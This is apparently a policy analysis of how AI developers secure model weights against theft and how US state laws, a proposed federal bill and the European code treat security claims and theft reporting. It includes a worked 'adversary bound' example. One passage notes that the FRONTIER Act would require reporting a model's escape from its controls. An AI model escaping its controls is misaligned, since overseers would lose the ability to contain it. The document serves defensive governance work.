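California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This ban is the part of the law most likely to apply when a developer's security and misuse claims don't match. Suppose a developer writes that "the overall risk of misuse is low" after testing only its API safeguards. If it knows that a state could probably steal the weights and benefit from them, the word "overall" could mislead readers.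 The statement would be much easier to defend if the developer said next to it that it doesn't cover states that steal the weights.

Large developers can also face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which gives some legal force to promises such as Anthropic's aim to be "highly protected against most attackers". But the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that never promised to stop state attackers can't be penalized for breaking that promise. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days, so a change like Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders in May 2025 could be lawful.

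The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on weights and its ban on misleading statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The stricter wording might oblige a developer to disclose which attackers it leaves out, though neither law expressly requires this. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could face a European fine of up to €1.5 billion.

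Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and requirements as close to those of California and New York. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the final law also included "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk.

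Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, this is the first such requirement in the United States. The audits should make security promises more credible, because an auditor could check whether limits on outgoing data exist and whether staff make exceptions to them. But the audits test compliance, so a developer could pass by keeping every promise in a framework that still fails to protect the weights from nation-states or insiders.

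A US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. It uses the clearer phrase "nonpublic model weights" and would require a similar compliance audit. For the largest developers, it would also require an assessment of whether the framework itself is adequate. The assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That risk could include the risk from theft, but large enough benefits could outweigh it even if security is weak.

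The bill isn't law, and its final wording is uncertain. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors published a plan to let state laws remain in force if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

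### When does a theft become reportable?

In California and New York, theft of the weights or unauthorised access to them counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a developer learns that a criminal group has copied its best model, these laws don't require it to report the theft while nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't clearly require a report either, because it applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, and a theft without injuries isn't yet a critical safety incident. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might still require a report.

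By the time someone is hurt, the thief may have had the model for months. The developer would also have to connect the injury to the stolen copy without any record of how it was used. These conditions make a report least likely soon after the theft, when it would be most useful because police might still find the only stolen copy.

According to a summary in the National Law Review, New York's 2025 bill treated theft of weights as reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been injured. The amended Act replaced this with California's narrower definition.

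The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights. It counts unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as theft, even if nobody copied them. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has taken measures to repair the harm as far as possible. It may also have to revise its report on the model if the theft undermines the case for accepting the risk.

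The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report unauthorised access even if it injured no one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, the deadline would be 72 hours, and developers would also have to report a model's escape from its controls, whether or not it caused harm. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 likewise treats exfiltration of the weights as a critical safety incident.

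Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that criminals have copied its weights. On 1 September it learns that somebody used the copy to injure one person.

| Rules | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| European code | 6 March |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were law | 4 March |
| California | 16 September |
| New York | 4 September |
| Illinois | Probably 4 September |

The Illinois date assumes that the state's law requires an injury, as its close match with the other two laws suggests. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms the 72-hour deadline. Without the 1 September injury, the developer would still have to report the theft under the European code, but not under the California or New York law.

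Employees might be able to report a theft sooner. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under this protection, a theft that causes only property damage also counts as a critical safety incident. A security engineer could therefore be legally protected for disclosing a theft that the company had no duty to report.

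### Would a developer that excludes states comply?

| Rules | Weight security | Misuse | Must both cover the same attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" protection | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Not expressly |
| European code | Stop non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Accept a model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | No, but the risk decision has to include theft |
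| California and New York | Describe practices against internal and external parties, and follow them | Describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | No, but statements about the risk must not mislead |
| Illinois | Probably the same, with annual audits from 2028 | Probably the same | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Describe security for nonpublic weights | Similar, with an outside judgement of adequacy for the largest developers | Not expressly |

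A large developer might have a security target that covers criminals, corporate spies and all insiders, but not states. It might test its API safeguards well and publish the conclusion that the overall risk of misuse is low, without having estimated what would happen if a state stole the weights.

This developer would probably not comply with the European code. If it has good reason to expect a state to try to steal the weights, it has to include states in its Security Goal. Even if it could justify leaving them out, it would need to consider theft by a state before finding the overall risk acceptable. The code is voluntary, so the developer could try to show compliance with Article 55 in another way, but it would still have to assess the same systemic risks.

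In California and New York, the exclusion would probably be lawful, because neither state requires protection from any particular attacker. The claim of low overall risk is less clearly lawful. The developer could argue that it honestly believed nation-states would gain little from the model and keep any copy to themselves. That defence would be weaker for a company that had said publicly, as Anthropic did in September, that it could no longer give such an assurance about expert users in biology.

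The answer for Illinois is probably the same. The annual audit might not expose the problem, since the developer never promised to stop nation-state attackers. An assessor under the FRONTIER Act could raise it, but might still find that the model's benefits outweighed the risk.

In the three states, the developer could fix the problem by narrowing its conclusion. It could say that misuse risk is low among people who can't steal the weights or get a stolen copy, and that it has not assessed the risk from theft by governments. That statement would be much less likely to mislead. But it would not satisfy the European code, which requires the developer to find the whole risk acceptable, including the part it can't prevent.

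## What must a combined adversary bound state?

A combined adversary bound is a list of the attackers who are unlikely to get a model's unsafeguarded help by any route, with the evidence for it. The developer must use the same adversary classes for every route and support a claim for each class on each route. It must also put an expiry date on its claim that nobody has stolen the weights, estimate the risk from attackers it excludes, and plan its response to a suspected theft.

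### What goes wrong without each requirement

A developer might test its API safeguards against novices and expert biologists, but design its security to stop criminals and corporate spies. It then can't tell whether its protections cover an expert biologist who works for a criminal group. A single list of attacker classes avoids this problem if it states the scientific skill, hacking skill, money and access of each class. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a step in this direction. For future models, the company prefers to specify the argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address", instead of listing required controls.

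With three classes and three routes, the developer needs nine claims, one for each class on each route. If it has no evidence for one of them, it should assume that its protections don't stop that class on that route. Anthropic's February risk report contained no claim about its contractors' platforms, where the classifiers had been off since the previous May. If the report had set out its claims in a table, an empty cell for those platforms might have prompted somebody to check them. The evidence also has to match the class. If testers with $50,000 fail to find a jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that a group with $1 million would fail too.

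If a claim about theft has an expiry date, it ends unless the developer renews it, so readers don't have to guess whether it still holds. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, but no expiry date. The next report may come six months later, so readers may be relying on a description almost seven months old. Anthropic promises to keep to the practices it describes or report noteworthy changes, but generally not until the next report.

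The risk from excluded attackers needs an estimate because leaving it out treats it as zero. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing named nation-states, company insiders and people who might get a job there under a false identity among the threats to its data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These threats overlap with the groups that the company's security target excludes. The estimate should include both the harm these attackers would do themselves and the harm others would do if the stolen weights spread.

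A developer that suspects a theft has commercial reasons to wait for proof, which can take weeks. Rules written beforehand make that delay harder to justify. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities. One possible plan is:

| What the developer knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| There is an unexplained alert on a system that holds weights | Suspends the "not stolen" claim that day, preserves the logs and stops copying new weights to the system |
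| Investigators can't rule out a theft within five days | Tells the authorities and every host, and delays releases that rely on the claim |
| Investigators confirm a theft | Withdraws the bound publicly, recalculates the risk for that thief and tells defenders what the model can do |

None of these steps recovers the copy, but acting early may help to contain it and gives defenders more time to prepare.

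### A worked bound for an invented model

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model in the earlier "not stolen" claim, considers three classes of attacker and three routes. It has this evidence:

| Class | Jailbreak | Access without classifiers | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: a basic science degree, $30,000, no hacking skill | Hired testers and a bounty programme | An audit of all traffic, and checks on contractors | Estimates of who might steal the weights and let them spread |
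| Criminal groups: ten professionals, $1 million | The same testers with a larger budget | Tests with deliberately leaked keys | Simulated thefts, and an outside search for intruders that expires on 1 March 2027 |
| States: 100 professionals, $10 million, spies | An automated search for jailbreaks | Vetting of contractors and exempt users | Expert judgement only |

The automated search resembles a system that Anthropic built and compared with the bounties it ran from April to September 2026. A search that does better than bounty hunters is good evidence about criminals, but weaker evidence about a state with a large team of specialists. The evidence about theft by states is weaker still, because the developer can't simulate a state's attack.

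The next table gives invented estimates of each attacker class's yearly chance of getting unsafeguarded help from the model. Each total is the sum of the chances for the three routes, which is cautious because the true chance can't be higher. The developer will cover a class only if its total is 1% or less.

| Class | Jailbreak | Access without classifiers | Stolen copy | Total | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
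| Novices | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | No |
| Criminal groups | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | No |
| States | 0.3% | 0.3% | **10%** | 10.6% | No |

The bound covers nobody, and the cell in bold is the reason. The developer estimates that criminal groups have a 0.4% chance of stealing the weights, and that their copy would reach novices half the time. A state's copy would have a 10% chance of reaching novices and the same chance of reaching criminals. The other two figures for stolen copies follow from these estimates:

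novices: 0.4% × 50% + 10% × 10% = 1.2%

criminal groups: 0.4% + 10% × 10% = 1.4%

Even if the developer closed the first two routes completely, the total for every attacker class would still be above 1%. If it had left states out of the calculation, it would have calculated totals of 0.5% for novices and 0.8% for criminal groups, and wrongly announced that its bound covered both.

Reducing the chance that a state steals the weights brings the classes in one at a time:

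| Chance that a state steals the weights | Classes the bound covers |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 5% | Novices |
| 2% | Novices and criminal groups |
| 0.4% | All three |

A lower chance of spread would also help. Novices would come within the limit if a state's copy of the weights had only a 5% chance of reaching them, but the developer can't test how well a foreign government guards its secrets.

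A real bound would need more rows and columns, including a row for employees with access to the weights and a column for distillation. The developer would also have to estimate how much harm states would do by using the model themselves.

### What can a developer do when security is the cap?

Security may well also set the limit on which attackers other developers' misuse arguments can cover. When Nevo proposed the national programme, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

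The most direct response is to raise security. Anthropic is postponing its next model's training by at least six weeks, and its stock market filing gave stronger protection against theft as the reason (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Delaying training is a sensible way to allow time for security improvements, because attackers can't steal the weights of a model that hasn't been trained.

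The work takes considerable staff and time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and replacing outside software with its own. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

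Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but we can't tell from that number whether a state's chance of stealing the weights has halved or barely changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that outsiders can't check the original training schedule or see when training begins.

Narrowing the public claim is much cheaper. The developer of Model A could publish this:

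> Novices without a stolen copy have at most a 0.3% chance per year of getting Model A's unsafeguarded help. We estimate a further 1.2% chance that they obtain a stolen copy, mainly because a state might steal the weights. These estimates expire on 1 March 2027.

The developer loses a reassuring headline this way, and perhaps some customers, but the risk to the public stays the same. Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders in May 2025 is only a partial example, because the policy's summary stayed as broad as before.

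A developer can also keep copies of the weights in fewer places. The closest example is Anthropic's new restricted clusters, where it trains and runs its most sensitive models. If a state had a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights from each of ten independent sites, its chance of at least one success would be 9.6%. With three sites it would be 3%, which would be enough to bring novices into Model A's bound. The improvement would be smaller if one stolen administrator's account gave access to several sites. Using fewer sites also limits capacity, and a developer that serves millions of customers may need several cloud hosts.

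Nevo suggests that governments build small secure facilities for running models. These could also house a model that turned out after training to need more protection. Moving it there would protect it only from later thefts, so the developer would need to be confident that nobody had already copied it.

If the developer withheld Model A by closing the service and every contractor platform, novices would still have a 1.2% chance of getting a stolen copy, which is above the limit. Withholding helps with theft mainly if it lets the developer move the weights from the machines that serve customers to somewhere more isolated. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

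Finally, the developer can argue that a theft would add little risk, as Anthropic does for its ASL-2 models. To support this argument, the developer must test the model without safeguards, including versions retrained the way a capable thief might retrain them. These tests cost far less than protecting the weights from a state, but the argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

A weaker version of the argument is that other companies' models already create the same danger. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies heavily on this comparison to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. It must also explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. These checks are useful because every company could make the same excuse while the total risk kept rising.

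The developer of a dangerous model should narrow its claim first, because it can do so immediately and the broader claim is misleading until it does. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and raising security then reduce the actual risk. The argument that theft would add little suits weaker models better.

### Can any company meet this standard?

The most serious objection is that no company acting alone can protect its weights from the strongest states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announces the February rewrite, says the company had expected this problem since its first policy in 2023. It had hoped governments would be helping by the time models became dangerous enough to need such protection, but they moved slowly. Anthropic also cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible". It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet,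 but thought this would defeat their purpose.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the rewritten policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't stop top-priority state operations alone, but that is a reason to put a high number in the cell for theft by states rather than leave the cell out. And a company that can't protect a model can still decide when to train it.

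Nevo thinks the market won't solve the problem, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't. Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own full-scale SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. American intelligence agencies and military hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's login details. These exercises would provide evidence about state attacks that no hired team can provide.

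The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence could make a state less likely to try, even if the defences stayed the same. Neither deterrence nor a government facility would remove the need for a bound. The facility would also give the government a copy of the weights, so the bound would need a row for that too.

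### Is a bound that excludes states worth having?

A bound that excludes the most dangerous thieves is still useful. Most people who might misuse a model are not states, and a regulator can use a sound claim about novices and criminals. If the bound openly excludes states, a government can also see which threats it has to deal with itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments, so even a limited bound would be an improvement.

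As Model A's totals show, though, the developer still has to include copies that spread from states to the classes it covers.

### Would publishing the limits help attackers?

A developer that publishes exactly whom it can stop also tells attackers how much effort they need. Anthropic kept its 2024 description of its planned ASL-3 security general to avoid weakening its defences. Publishing details such as which sites hold copies of the weights, which controls have exceptions, and how often staff notice a simulated theft is a real danger. Publishing a list of adversary classes is much less dangerous, because a capable state would hardly be surprised to learn that a private company doesn't expect to stop it, and Anthropic already publishes which attackers it excludes.

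The developer can therefore publish the classes, the overall result and the expiry date, perhaps with ranges instead of exact probabilities, and give the full table to outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy provides for most of this. The company must acknowledge each redaction, and reviewers must say whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report. Anthropic must arrange this outside review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of any report, though that review may be private.

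Sharing the full table inside the company is also risky, because some of the excluded attackers may work there. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Two hundred employees is still a large group to trust with a list of weak points, so the most sensitive details, such as the location of decoy weights, should go to fewer people.
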